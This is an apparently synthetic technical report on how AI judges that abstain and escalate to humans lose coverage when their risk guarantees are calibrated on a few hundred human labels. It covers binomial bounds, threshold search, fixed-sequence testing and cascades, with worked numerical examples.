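# Coverage lost by abstaining AI judges calibrated on small human-labeled sets

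## How an abstaining AI judge works and what coverage loss means

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models in place of a human. Developers use such judges because there are far more outputs to grade than people to grade them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts from the example of one million pairs of model outputs, which is too many for people to annotate. An AI judge can grade that many fairly cheaply. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of GPT-6 at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, or $12,000 for the million. Human labels cost much more when the work needs expertise, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. An evaluation team can therefore easily end up with a huge number of AI judgments and only a few hundred human labels to check them against.

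Much of this grading is pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Human experts do the same job in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from professionals' work products that also offers an experimental automated grader. Other judges score one output at a time. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic tool that estimates how often a model shows a given behavior across generated scenarios. They report that its results correlate strongly with their own hand-made labels.

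An AI judge is evaluated by human agreement, the share of its accepted verdicts that match the human label, or the majority label when several people labeled an item. On ChatArena, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 77.8% of pairs. Someone who needs 90% agreement cannot use that judge on all the data, but may still be able to use it on part of the data if its errors are mostly among its low-confidence verdicts.

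### The selective judge

To sort sure verdicts from unsure ones, each verdict needs a confidence score, a number s(x) between 0 and 1 for item x. The simplest choice is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Jung and colleagues use a costlier one, which they call simulated annotators: they prompt the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities. Write f(x) for the judge's verdict and λ for a threshold on the score. The selective judge is then the rule

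verdict on x = f(x) if s(x) ≥ λ, and no verdict if s(x) < λ.

In the second case the judge abstains. The item may then go to a stronger judge or to a human, which is called escalation. A cascade is a chain of judges, cheapest first, in which each judge handles the items the earlier ones abstained on.

Coverage and risk describe how a selective judge performs. Coverage is the share of all items that receive a verdict, C(λ) = P(s(x) ≥ λ). Risk is the true error rate among the accepted verdicts, R(λ) = P(f(x) ≠ y | s(x) ≥ λ), where y is the human label, so risk is one minus human agreement. Neither number means much alone, since a judge that answers ten items out of a million and gets all ten right has zero risk but too little coverage to be useful.

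The user supplies two more numbers. The risk limit α is the highest risk she will allow, for example 0.10 for 90% human agreement. The failure probability δ is needed because she has to estimate R(λ) from a calibration set of N human-labeled items, drawn from the same source as the items to be judged. Only the calibration items that score above a given threshold can be used to estimate the error rate there. Their labels are called the accepted labels, and n is the number of them. If N is 500 and half of all items score above the threshold, the estimate uses about 250 labels.

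The obvious procedure, picking the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate among those n labels stays below α, often misses the target. Jung and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, using 500 calibration labels and a target of 90% agreement. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured agreement reached the target in 47.5% of runs, a percentage called the guarantee success rate. An observed error rate just under the limit is about as likely to understate the judge's true error rate as to overstate it, so the chosen threshold has only about an even chance of meeting the target.

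What she wants instead is a threshold λ̂ with

P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the draw of the calibration set. With δ = 0.10, at least nine calibration sets in ten must yield a threshold whose true risk is within the limit. This is a calibration-conditional guarantee. A marginal guarantee is weaker: it keeps the risk within α on average over calibration sets and promises nothing about the one set the user happens to hold. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer a guarantee of the marginal kind for pairwise judging. Jung and colleagues offer the calibration-conditional kind, and they pay for it by holding α against the binomial upper bound, the highest true error rate still compatible, at confidence 1 − δ, with the errors seen among the accepted labels. The distance between the observed rate and that bound is the safety margin.

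### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots a judge's error rate on the items it answers against the share of items it answers, as it moves from its most confident verdicts to its least. Drawing the curve requires knowing the correct answer to every item. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits it to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. If the confidence score is good, the curve starts near zero and climbs to the judge's overall error rate when it answers everything, whereas a worthless score gives a flat curve. Real curves can also fall in places. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-4's verdicts by confidence and found that agreement with humans did not always rise from one group to the next, whether confidence came from plain probabilities or simulated annotators.

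Now draw a horizontal line at α. The ideal threshold λ* is the loosest threshold whose true risk is within α, which is the last point at which the curve lies on or under the line. Nobody can pick it in practice, since that would take exact knowledge of the curve. The certified threshold λ̂ is the one a user actually gets, from the calibration set and by a rule that carries a statistical guarantee. Coverage loss is the difference in coverage between the two,

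coverage loss = C(λ*) − C(λ̂),

for the same judge and the same confidence score. It is usually positive. It turns negative when the calibration labels happen to make the judge look better than it is and the certified threshold lands beyond the ideal one. The accepted verdicts then break the risk limit, so under a valid calibration-conditional guarantee this happens for at most a share δ of calibration sets.

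All figures in the table are calculated from an invented judge that illustrates the definitions. Its risk on the most confident fraction c of items is 0.20c, so risk rises linearly from zero to 20% as coverage grows to include all items. The errors made up to coverage c amount to 0.20c² of all items. The slope of that expression, 0.40c, is the error rate of the least confident items accepted at that coverage.

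| Coverage c | Risk among accepted verdicts | Error rate of the items just let in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 75% | 15% | 30% |
| 100% | 20% | 40% |

With α = 0.10, the ideal coverage is 50%, because the error rate among accepted verdicts, 0.20c, reaches 0.10 at c = 0.50. Items just inside the ideal threshold are wrong 20% of the time, twice the limit, and are accepted only because safer items lower the average. The risk limit applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, not to each one. On a million pairs, a judge using the ideal threshold would decide 500,000 and get about 50,000 of them wrong. Each percentage point of coverage loss moves another 10,000 pairs from the judge to people.

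The example judge resembles a strong judge of 2023 or 2024. Its error rate is close to the 22.2% implied by GPT-4's agreement on ChatArena. Its ranking can be measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The example judge's AUROC is 0.71, and Jung and colleagues report 0.723 and 0.755 for GPT-4-turbo with simulated annotators on their two test sets. The example is too pessimistic for easy workloads in 2026. Li and colleagues tested JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a decision with probabilities, and it was right on 94.7% of the 3,744 benchmark items where its confidence was 0.9 or more. But escalation can still be heavy. On two new workloads where the judge had to work out which answer was correct, their cascade passed 74% of the pairs on to GPT-6.

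### Why items go to a human

The example judge sends half of its items to people even at the ideal threshold, and none of that half is coverage loss. Items go to people for three different reasons, and a published coverage figure doesn't separate them.

Some coverage is lost because the judge is wrong too often. Even a perfect confidence score, which would rank every correct verdict ahead of every wrong one, couldn't recover it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this perfect ranking as the upper limit for any abstaining classifier. The example judge gets 80 of 100 items right, and to those it could add 8.9 wrong verdicts before the risk reached 10%, giving a coverage of 88.9%. It would have to abstain on the other 11.1%, because any more wrong verdicts would push the risk above 10%. A stronger judge would lose less coverage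 this way, but perhaps still some, since people disagree among themselves. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per item on ChatArena and found that, on average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority where the judge gave a verdict and 81.5% where it abstained.

The example judge loses far more coverage to poor ranking. Its actual confidence score mixes wrong verdicts in among the right ones, which lowers coverage by 38.9 points, from the ideal 88.9% to 50%. If the score carried no information, the curve would be flat at 20%, above the limit everywhere, and the judge could accept nothing. More human labels for calibration do not help with this, and neither does rescaling the score so that verdicts given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Coverage depends on the order of the items, and Rabanser and Papernot show that such rescaling rarely changes that order.

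Certification reduces coverage further, even with the same judge and score. The user does not know where the curve crosses α, so to meet the guarantee, she has to stop early enough to be safe. The coverage loss is the difference between 50% and the coverage at the certified threshold. Of the three reductions in coverage, only this one comes from having few labels.

Badshah and colleagues write in *SCOPE* that methods built on exact binomial bounds and fixed-sequence testing (testing thresholds in a set order, strictest first, and stopping at the first failure) meet the risk limit by rejecting a large fraction of queries. That may well be true, but a weak judge or a poor score would also cause many rejections, even under the ideal threshold. To tell how much coverage the bound loses, one has to know how much the ideal threshold would give.

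Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall from perfect ranking more finely, into label noise, limits of the model, ranking error, statistical noise from finite data, and a remainder for things like a shift between the calibration data and the data met in use. Label noise and model limits together make up what this report calls the judge's wrongness, and ranking error is the same in both schemes. Their statistical term is related to coverage loss but measures something different. It bounds how far measured accuracy may stray from true accuracy at a fixed coverage, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Coverage loss measures how many items are given up to stay within a fixed risk limit.

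### Where the method comes from

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer dates from the 1950s. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep networks and added the risk guarantee. Their procedure takes a trained classifier, a confidence function, a target risk, a failure probability and a labeled sample, and searches for a confidence threshold that keeps an upper bound on the risk below the target. They define the best rule as the one with the highest coverage among those that satisfy the guarantee, which is why coverage became the figure to report. They require only that the confidence function rank items sensibly.

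In that work, Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated on about 5,000 labeled examples from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For a target risk of 5% and a failure probability of only 0.001, their threshold had an observed error of 4.54%, less than half a percentage point below the target. With so many labels, the guarantee reduced coverage very little, so there was little reason to study the loss.

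Jung and colleagues applied the method to AI judges in a paper at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They used human preferences as the labels and a smaller calibration set of 500 items, or 392 for their smallest dataset. They also replaced the earlier search with fixed-sequence testing and extended the guarantee to cascades. Several 2026 papers build on this work. For example, Jin and colleagues train a separate model to produce the confidence score, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from pairs to choices among several candidates.

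These studies usually measure abstention but not the human review that would follow it. The algorithm in *Trust or Escalate* returns a verdict only when some judge in the cascade is confident enough to give one, and it drops the remaining items. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) describe flagging uncertain items for human review, but they note in a footnote that they did not implement it. Li and colleagues do resolve the uncertain items, but with a stronger AI judge. One exception is *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a content moderation study that prices reviewers' time by the hour and sets the cost of one review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected error.

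The omission makes escalation look more reliable than it is. By Jung and colleagues' figure, 81.5% of annotators side with the majority on the items GPT-4-era judges decline, so a single reviewer drawn from the same group would disagree with the majority on nearly one such item in five. That is about as often as the example judge errs overall. The problem is milder for coverage loss, because the extra items it sends to reviewers are ones the judge could have decided within the risk limit.

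## How the safety margin from few labels becomes escalated items

To certify a threshold, a user counts the k errors among the n accepted labels above it. The user then tests whether k is small enough, given n, to conclude that the judge's true error rate above that threshold is at most α.

### Testing a single threshold

If the true error rate above the threshold is r, each accepted label has a chance r of showing an error, and k follows a binomial distribution. The chance of seeing k errors or fewer is

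P(Bin(n, r) ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, …, k,

which falls as r rises. The binomial upper bound is the value of r at which this chance has fallen to δ. The user accepts the threshold if the bound is at most α.

Suppose that α and δ are both 0.10 and that 250 of 500 calibration items score above the threshold. With 18 errors, the observed error rate is 7.2% and the bound is 9.8%, so the threshold passes. With 19 errors, the bound is 10.2% and the threshold fails. In this example, certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires an observed rate of about 7%.

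She can run the same test without computing the bound. The bound is at most α exactly when

P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ.

In words, she supposes that the true error rate is exactly at the limit and calculates how often chance alone would produce a record at least as good as hers. The answer is about 8% of the time for 18 errors in 250, and about 12% for 19. This form of the test shows why the guarantee holds, since a threshold whose true risk is above α passes with a probability of at most δ. But the example judge's ideal threshold has a true risk of exactly 10%, so it also passes in only about 8% of calibration sets. The test has to reject it nearly always because it cannot distinguish it from a threshold that is slightly too loose.

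The margin is wide because n is small, and a better formula would not narrow it much. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe this bound as the tightest possible for one classifier tested on one labeled sample.

Labeling more items (N) helps only by raising the number that pass the threshold (n). In their proof, Geifman and El-Yaniv treat those n items as a random sample of the items the judge would decide. A user who pays for 500 labels and wants to certify a threshold with 20% coverage can use only 100 of them to certify it.

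The table gives the largest number of errors that passes at α = δ = 0.10, calculated from the exact test.

| Accepted labels n | Errors allowed | Highest observed error rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 38 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| 250 | 18 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8.7% |

The first row is a hard minimum. With no errors, the test reduces to (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α) = 21.9. A judge whose true error rate is exactly α would make no errors on 21 labels 10.9% of the time, slightly more than δ allows. So a threshold that accepts only 21 calibration items cannot pass, even if the judge is right on all of them. A risk limit of 5% raises the minimum to 45 accepted labels, and a limit of 1% raises it to 230.

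### From the margin to lost coverage

For larger n, the binomial distribution is close to a normal one, and this gives a simple formula for the loss. When the true error rate is α, the observed rate among n labels scatters around α with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/n). To pass, it has to come out about z standard deviations below α, where z is 1.28 for δ = 0.10 and 1.64 for δ = 0.05. So

margin ≈ z · √(α(1 − α)/n).

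In a typical calibration set the observed error rate is close to the true one. The user can then expect to certify the threshold at which the true risk plus the margin equals α, whereas at the ideal threshold the true risk alone equals α. She has to give up coverage until the risk has dropped by the size of the margin. How much coverage that takes depends on the slope of the risk–coverage curve. Writing C* for the ideal coverage and S for the slope there, and using the fact that about N · C* labels lie above the ideal threshold,

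coverage loss ≈ margin / S ≈ z · √(α(1 − α)/(N · C*)) / S.

For the example judge, C* is 0.50 and S is 0.20. With 500 labels, the margin is 1.28 × √(0.09/250), or 2.4 percentage points. Dividing by S gives a coverage loss of 12 points, or five points for each point of risk the user leaves unused.

The formula slightly underestimates the loss, because a stricter threshold accepts fewer labels, which increases the margin. Solving for the threshold where risk plus margin equals α accounts for this and gives a loss of 14 points instead of 12.

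Under this formula, the loss shrinks roughly with 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The loss also grows when the curve is flatter. The slope at the ideal threshold is (e − α)/C*, where e is the error rate of the items just inside that threshold. For the example judge, e is 20%, so the slope is (0.20 − 0.10)/0.50 = 0.20. If e were only slightly above the limit α, dropping those items would barely lower the average error rate, and the user would have to drop a great many.

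A variant of the example judge with risk 0.05 + 0.10c also crosses 10% risk at 50% coverage, but with half the slope. The formula predicts that the loss doubles to 24 points, but the actual loss is larger. With 500 labels, no threshold passes in a typical run, because the margin grows faster than the risk falls as coverage shrinks. The variant needs 2,000 labels to reach the coverage that the steeper judge reaches with 500, or four times as many.

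The normal approximation is good enough for understanding the loss but not for certifying a threshold. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on verifying language models' written reasoning, notes that a guarantee built on the approximation holds only in the limit of large samples, not for a sample of a given size.

### The example judge with different numbers of labels

The next table gives the example judge's typical certified coverage at α = δ = 0.10. In the exact column, typical coverage is the coverage at the loosest threshold that passes its own test in at least half of all calibration sets. All figures are calculated for each threshold separately, so they exclude the additional coverage lost by searching over many thresholds. Results from real calibration sets will vary around these figures.

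| Human labels N | Certified coverage, normal approximation | Certified coverage, exact binomial | Coverage loss, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | none | none | 50 points |
| 200 | 17% | none | 50 points |
| 300 | 30% | 27% | 23 points |
| 500 | 36% | 35% | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 10 points |
| 2,000 | 43% | 43% | 7 points |
| 5,000 | 46% | 46% | 4 points |

The row for 500 labels matters most in practice. Jung and colleagues used 500 labels and δ = 0.10 on their larger datasets, and Jin and colleagues kept both settings in 2026. With these settings, the example judge would decide about 350,000 of a million pairs instead of 500,000. People would review another 150,000 pairs, about 83% of which the judge would have gotten right.

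Escalating the extra items does make the accepted verdicts more reliable. At 35% coverage the true risk is 7%, so the accepted verdicts agree with people 93% of the time, three points more than the 90% the user asked for. She may well be glad of the extra agreement, but she has no way of knowing that she has it and can certify only 90%.

More labels help a lot at first, then less as the set grows. Going from 500 to 1,000 labels recovers 5 points of coverage, or 50,000 pairs in a million. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 recovers only about 3 points. That is still worthwhile for a million pairs, where the 3,000 extra labels save about 30,000 reviews, but not for 5,000 pairs, where they would save about 150.

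*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), an earlier paper on the same kind of calibration, gives a more optimistic rule of thumb: with a risk limit of 10%, about 1,000 calibration points are enough to bring the true risk not far below the limit. The example judge fits this rule, since its certified threshold with 1,000 labels has a true risk of 8%. But a small gap in risk can mean a large loss of coverage, and the lost coverage is what affects the user. Here, the two unused points of risk reduce coverage by ten points, a fifth of what the judge could have decided.

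### When nothing passes

Below about 200 labels, the example judge's coverage drops abruptly to zero, because a stricter threshold removes labels along with the errors. With 200 labels, the threshold at 50% coverage has a risk of 10% and a margin of 3.8 points, which together are far over the 10% limit. At 20% coverage the risk falls to 4%, but only 40 accepted labels remain and the margin rises to 6.1 points. At 10% coverage the risk is 2% and the margin is 8.6 points. Under the normal approximation, the two add up to exactly 10% at one point in between, at 17% coverage.

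The exact test is stricter at such small counts. With 200 labels, no single threshold passes in more than about 40% of calibration sets, and with 150, the best threshold passes in about a third. The user therefore usually certifies nothing and escalates every item, including the half that the judge could have decided within the limit. The judge is the same one as in the row for 5,000 labels, so she would be wrong to conclude from the failed test that it is useless.

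A stricter limit requires more labels to avoid the collapse. At α = 0.05, the example judge's ideal coverage is 25%, and by the normal approximation a typical run needs about 840 labels before any threshold passes. So 500 labels would usually give no coverage for a target of 95% agreement, though they give a usable result for 90%.

### Measurements with different numbers of labels

Few studies of AI judges vary the size of the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues did so in their study of judges that search the web when unsure. They calibrated on between 200 and 1,500 of the 2,000 questions in each dataset, each time with the binomial bound at δ = 0.05. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged whether its own answers were correct. The table shows the average coverage over random splits.

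| Dataset and risk limit | 200 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 1,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, α = 0.05 | 2% | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| TriviaQA, α = 0.10 | 38% | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| HotpotQA, α = 0.10 | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| HotpotQA, α = 0.15 | 25% | 41% | 49% | 53% |

On TriviaQA at α = 0.10, coverage rises by 16 points, then 9, then 3. These gains are close to those from a rough 1/√N rule. If the coverage loss shrank exactly with 1/√N and the first gain were 16 points, the next two would be 8 and 4 (calculated from the reported figures).

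More labels barely increase coverage on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. At α = 0.10, the judge covers 3% of the items with 200 labels and 4% with 1,500. The most likely reason is that few of its verdicts are reliable enough at any threshold, so even the ideal coverage is very low. A user who saw only the 3% might blame her small calibration set and pay for more labels needlessly.

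Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises z from 1.64 to 2.33. In their results with 1,000 labels, this reduced coverage on TriviaQA at α = 0.10 from 63% to 53%.

The labels behind these numbers came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, so they are probably more uniform than human preferences. The threshold search in these runs was also not corrected, so coverage is somewhat higher than a strict guarantee would allow. Neither weakness should change the general pattern much.

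Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and certified thresholds for a 5% risk limit. With the best kind of confidence score, certified coverage was 70.8% with 250 labels, 80.6% with 500 and 84.8% with 1,000. The results come from a single training run and the three calibration sets overlap, so the exact gains from adding labels are uncertain.

Gogulapati's margin is also much wider than a judge study would normally use, because the guarantee covers 315 tests at once and each test gets only a small share of δ. At that level, certification requires at least 171 accepted labels, even if none of them reveals an error (calculated). With 250 labels in total, a confidence score could certify something only if it ranked about two thirds of the images ahead of nearly every mistake. The plain confidence scores did. A score based on how far an image lies from typical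 examples of its class did not, and neither did a combination of that distance with the plain scores, so both certified nothing at 250 labels. The combination reached 80.6% with 1,000 labels.

Gogulapati concludes that when labels are scarce, a noisier score both ranks items less accurately and leads to a looser bound. The same should hold for AI judges.

### A judge that needs no abstention

The example judge would abstain on half its items in any case. A second invented judge is wrong on 8% of all items, and its risk on the most confident fraction c is 0.08c. This risk never reaches the limit of α = 0.10, so the judge's ideal coverage is 100% and every item it escalates is coverage loss.

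The slope formula doesn't apply here because there is no crossing point. The result depends instead on whether the margin at full coverage fits within the two percentage points between 8% and 10%. By the normal approximation, it fits with about 370 or more labels.

With 500 labels, the user can expect about 40 errors. The bound for 40 errors in 500 is 9.8%, so the test passes and the judge decides every item. But a calibration set with 42 errors would fail, and that could easily happen by chance.

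With 200 labels, she can expect 16 errors but can have no more than 14 to pass, so full coverage usually fails. The exact test typically certifies about 87% coverage, compared with 89% for the normal approximation. About 13% of the items then go to people only because the calibration set is small. On a million pairs that is 130,000 reviews, and the judge was already right on about 85% of them. With 300 more labels, she could have avoided most of these reviews.

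The two invented judges, the first with 500 labels and the second with 200, both end up with about 173 accepted labels, about 12 of them errors, so the test gives the same result for both. The first has a coverage of 35% and the second 87%, because 173 is a larger share of 200 labels than of 500.

The number of labels needed for full coverage rises steeply as a judge's error rate approaches the limit. A judge that errs on 9% of items is only one percentage point below the limit and needs about 1,480 labels instead of 370. This judge is good enough to use without any human review, but a team with a few hundred labels usually could not show that.

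Badshah and colleagues report a real case of this kind. With web search, their judge was wrong on about 16% of TriviaQA items, so it did not need to abstain at α = 0.20. It covered 96% of the items with 200 labels, 99% with 500 and 100% with 1,000. The loss was small partly because the judge's error rate was about four points below α instead of two.

Gogulapati's classifier lost more coverage. It was wrong on 7.1% of all test images, so it could have accepted every image and stayed within a 10% error limit. Even with the best scores, it rejected about 11% of the images with 250 labels and about 6% with 500. Another 500 labels made no difference, because the candidate thresholds were about five percentage points of coverage apart and the next threshold still failed.

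## Extra loss from searching for a threshold and from chaining judges

The calculations so far apply to a single threshold, chosen before anyone looked at the labels. In practice, a user doesn't know in advance which threshold to test, so she tries many on the same calibration set and keeps the loosest one that passes. To preserve her guarantee, she then has to make each test stricter or restrict the search, and both reduce coverage. A cascade reduces coverage further because each of its judges needs its own threshold.

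### Why the search breaks a single-threshold guarantee

Each threshold whose true risk is above α has at most a δ chance of passing. If the user tries several such thresholds, the chance that at least one passes can be higher than δ.

If a judge's error rate is just above 10% at every confidence level, every threshold breaks the limit when α = δ = 0.10. A threshold that accepts 22 labels passes if none is an error, which happens in 9.8% of calibration sets. A looser threshold that accepts 38 labels passes with at most one error, which happens in 9.5%. If the user tests both and takes whichever passes, she accepts a bad threshold in 14.3% of calibration sets. Testing a third threshold that accepts 52 labels raises this to 17.3% (all calculated).

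Each added threshold raises the failure rate by less than ten percentage points because the thresholds share labels. The 38 labels include the 22, so luck in those 22 makes both tests easier to pass. But the failure rate keeps rising as she adds thresholds, and a fine-grained search can involve hundreds.

### Dividing δ among the thresholds

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction. To try m thresholds, the user tests each one at δ/m instead of δ. The chance that any bad threshold passes is then at most m · δ/m = δ, even if the tests are dependent. She can choose any threshold that passes, for any reason.

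With a few hundred labels, this correction greatly reduces coverage. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which presents a general method for calibrating models with guarantees, searched a grid of 1,001 thresholds for an image classifier that can abstain. Under Bonferroni, each test on such a grid would get a δ of about 0.0001. At α = 0.10, a threshold would then need 88 accepted labels with no errors, instead of 22 (calculated).

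Even with a coarser grid of only ten thresholds, each test gets a δ of 0.01, and z rises from 1.28 to 2.33. With 500 labels, every threshold for the example judge then has less than a 50% chance of passing (calculated).

Most of this strictness is unnecessary. Bonferroni allows for the worst case, in which the bad thresholds pass by chance on different calibration sets. Neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same items, so they tend to pass by chance on the same sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the actual failure rate under Bonferroni is typically much smaller than δ.

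MAPIE, a software library for this kind of calibration, also offers a less wasteful version, the Bonferroni–Holm procedure, which relaxes the tests step by step as thresholds pass. But its first step is still a test at δ/m, so it can't help a user for whom no threshold passes at that level. Another approach computes one bound that holds at all thresholds at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed such a bound for a related problem and found it very conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 items.

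### Testing in a fixed order

Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing instead of Bonferroni because Bonferroni may be too conservative with so many thresholds. Before looking at any labels, the user orders the thresholds from strictest to loosest. She then tests each one in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The last threshold that passed is certified.

The user doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds. Let λ_b be the first threshold in the sequence whose true risk is above α. Which threshold this is depends on the judge, not on the calibration labels. The user can end up with a bad threshold only if she reaches λ_b and it passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Later thresholds don't increase this probability, because she reaches them only if λ_b has passed.

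Jung and colleagues omit this step from their written proof. They show that the binomial bound holds for any one threshold, then apply it directly to the threshold that the search selected. That would be a mistake for an arbitrary search, as the 17.3% above illustrates. Their result still holds because the argument about λ_b supplies the missing step.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the method's failure rate is exactly the chance that λ_b passes. When the risk at λ_b is only just above the limit, this chance is close to δ, so the method uses nearly all of the allowed failure probability. In one of their experiments, they calibrated a model that labels photographs on 4,000 images, allowing half of the assigned labels to be wrong on average. The median image received six labels under fixed-sequence testing and five under Bonferroni. They report large gains over Bonferroni more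 generally.

### Where the sequence starts

Fixed-sequence testing is most likely to fail at the start, because the strictest thresholds come first and have the fewest accepted labels. If ten of 500 calibration items score above 0.999, a sequence that starts at λ = 0.999 fails on its first test even if the judge got all ten right, because a pass needs at least 22 labels. The user then certifies nothing, although a looser threshold might have passed easily.

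Jung and colleagues give 0.999 as an example of the first threshold to test and state no minimum number of accepted labels. Taken literally, their formula can never certify a threshold, because it requires every higher threshold to pass too, including those so strict that they accept no items. A working version has to start at a threshold low enough to accept some items.

Whether a starting point of 0.999 is too strict depends on the confidence score. An overconfident judge may score hundreds of items above 0.999, which gives the first test plenty of labels. Simulated annotators reduce overconfidence, so fewer items are likely to score that high. A user who improves her confidence score but keeps the same starting point could therefore lose all her coverage.

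In their experiment with the abstaining image classifier, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold with fewer than 25 accepted labels. This cutoff mattered little because they had 5,000 calibration images and a risk limit of 15%. With 500 labels and a limit of 10%, the cutoff would be too low, because a threshold that accepts 25 labels passes only if all 25 verdicts are correct. A threshold needs at least 38 accepted labels to pass with one error.

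The example judge makes at least one error among its 37 most confident verdicts in about 43% of calibration sets. In all of those sets, a user who starts at 22 labels and loosens the threshold one label at a time has to stop below 8% coverage. The next table compares this starting point with two later ones, for 500 labels and α = δ = 0.10. Its figures are approximate and come from following the judge's errors down its ranking.

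| First threshold tested | Calibration sets that certify nothing | Coverage reached in half of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 22 labels | 18% | 12% |
| Accepts 52 labels | 10% | 27% |
| Accepts 100 labels | 22% | 30% |

A single threshold at 35% coverage, chosen in advance, would pass its test in half of all calibration sets. The search therefore reduces the example judge's coverage by about 5 points with a good starting point and by 23 with a bad one, on top of the 15 points lost to the margin.

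Starting late is also risky because if the first threshold, which accepts 100 labels, fails, the user can't fall back on a stricter one. About a fifth of the time, she ends up with no usable threshold. Starting at 52 labels halves that risk and lowers typical coverage by only about three points, so it seems the better choice for this judge. She could also take larger steps, since each extra test is another chance to stop too early.

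The user must choose the starting threshold without looking at the calibration labels, but she can freely look at confidence scores on unlabeled items. If she scores a few thousand of them, she can find the threshold that about a tenth of all items exceed. That threshold will accept about 50 of 500 calibration items.

### Several starting points

A user who is unsure which threshold in the sequence to test first can start from several. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, she gives each starting threshold an equal share of δ, then moves from each toward looser thresholds until a test fails. They suggest about 20 evenly spaced starting points as an example.

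With few labels, 20 starting points are far too many. Each would get a δ of 0.005, and the example judge with 500 labels would again have no threshold with an even chance of passing. Two starting points are workable. By the normal approximation, halving δ reduces the coverage of the loosest threshold that typically passes from 36% to 30%, which is about what a single well-placed start achieves.

Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend starting the search at several thresholds when nobody knows in advance where the risk is lowest. For an AI judge, the risk is usually lowest among the most confident verdicts, but some judges' top scores are unreliable. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people does not always rise with its confidence. For a judge like that, a second start at a lower threshold could keep the search going when the first test fails.

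The user can also reuse shares of δ through a more general scheme that Angelopoulos and colleagues take from the statistics of clinical trials. When a threshold passes its test, the user transfers its share of δ to the neighboring thresholds. A sequence of tests that reaches the next starting point then continues with both shares.

They also propose using some of the labels to learn a good order and the rest to run the tests, an option MAPIE offers too. Learning an order is rarely worthwhile for a single judge, because the confidence score already supplies a sensible one. If the user uses 250 of her 500 labels to learn the order, the example judge's typical coverage falls from 36% to 26% by the normal approximation. Learning an order makes more sense when several thresholds have to change together. The judge with web search that Badshah and colleagues studied has two thresholds, and a cascade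 has one for every judge.

### How Jung and colleagues calibrate a cascade

Jung and colleagues avoid ordering combinations of thresholds by calibrating the judges one after another. For m judges, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the cheapest judge and all N labels.
2. Find this judge's threshold by fixed-sequence testing at the risk limit α, with δ/m in place of δ.
3. Remove the labeled items that score at or above the threshold, since this judge will decide them.
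4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next judge, using only the remaining labels.

A judge that can't certify any threshold decides nothing and leaves all its items and labels to the next one.

To see why the guarantee holds, let R_i be the true error rate of judge i on the items that reach it and that it decides. Let w_i be its share of all the verdicts the cascade gives. The shares add up to one, so the cascade's risk is a weighted average,

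R = w_1 · R_1 + … + w_m · R_m ≤ max R_i.

If R is above α, at least one R_i must be above α too. Each judge's own test keeps the probability of that at or below δ/m, so

P(R > α) ≤ P(R_i > α for some i) ≤ m · δ/m = δ.

The labels left over for the next judge are not quite a fresh sample of the items that will reach it, although the proof treats them as one. The search for the first judge's threshold stopped because one more group of items contained too many errors, and those items stay in the pool. The effect should be small when the search steps are small. It is probably conservative, since items that one judge got wrong tend to be hard for the next judge as well.

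### What the cascade gives away

Dividing δ by three raises z from 1.28 to 1.83. For the example judge with 500 labels, this alone reduces typical certified coverage from about 36% to 26%, by the normal approximation. That sends another 100,000 of every million pairs to people. The user would need about twice as many labels to recover the lost coverage.

Each judge uses up its share of δ whether or not it certifies anything. If the cheapest judge is too weak to pass at any threshold, the user has tightened the tests for the other judges and gained nothing. She should therefore be reluctant to add a judge that she doesn't expect to decide many items. Using two judges instead of three would raise the example judge's coverage from 26% to 30%.

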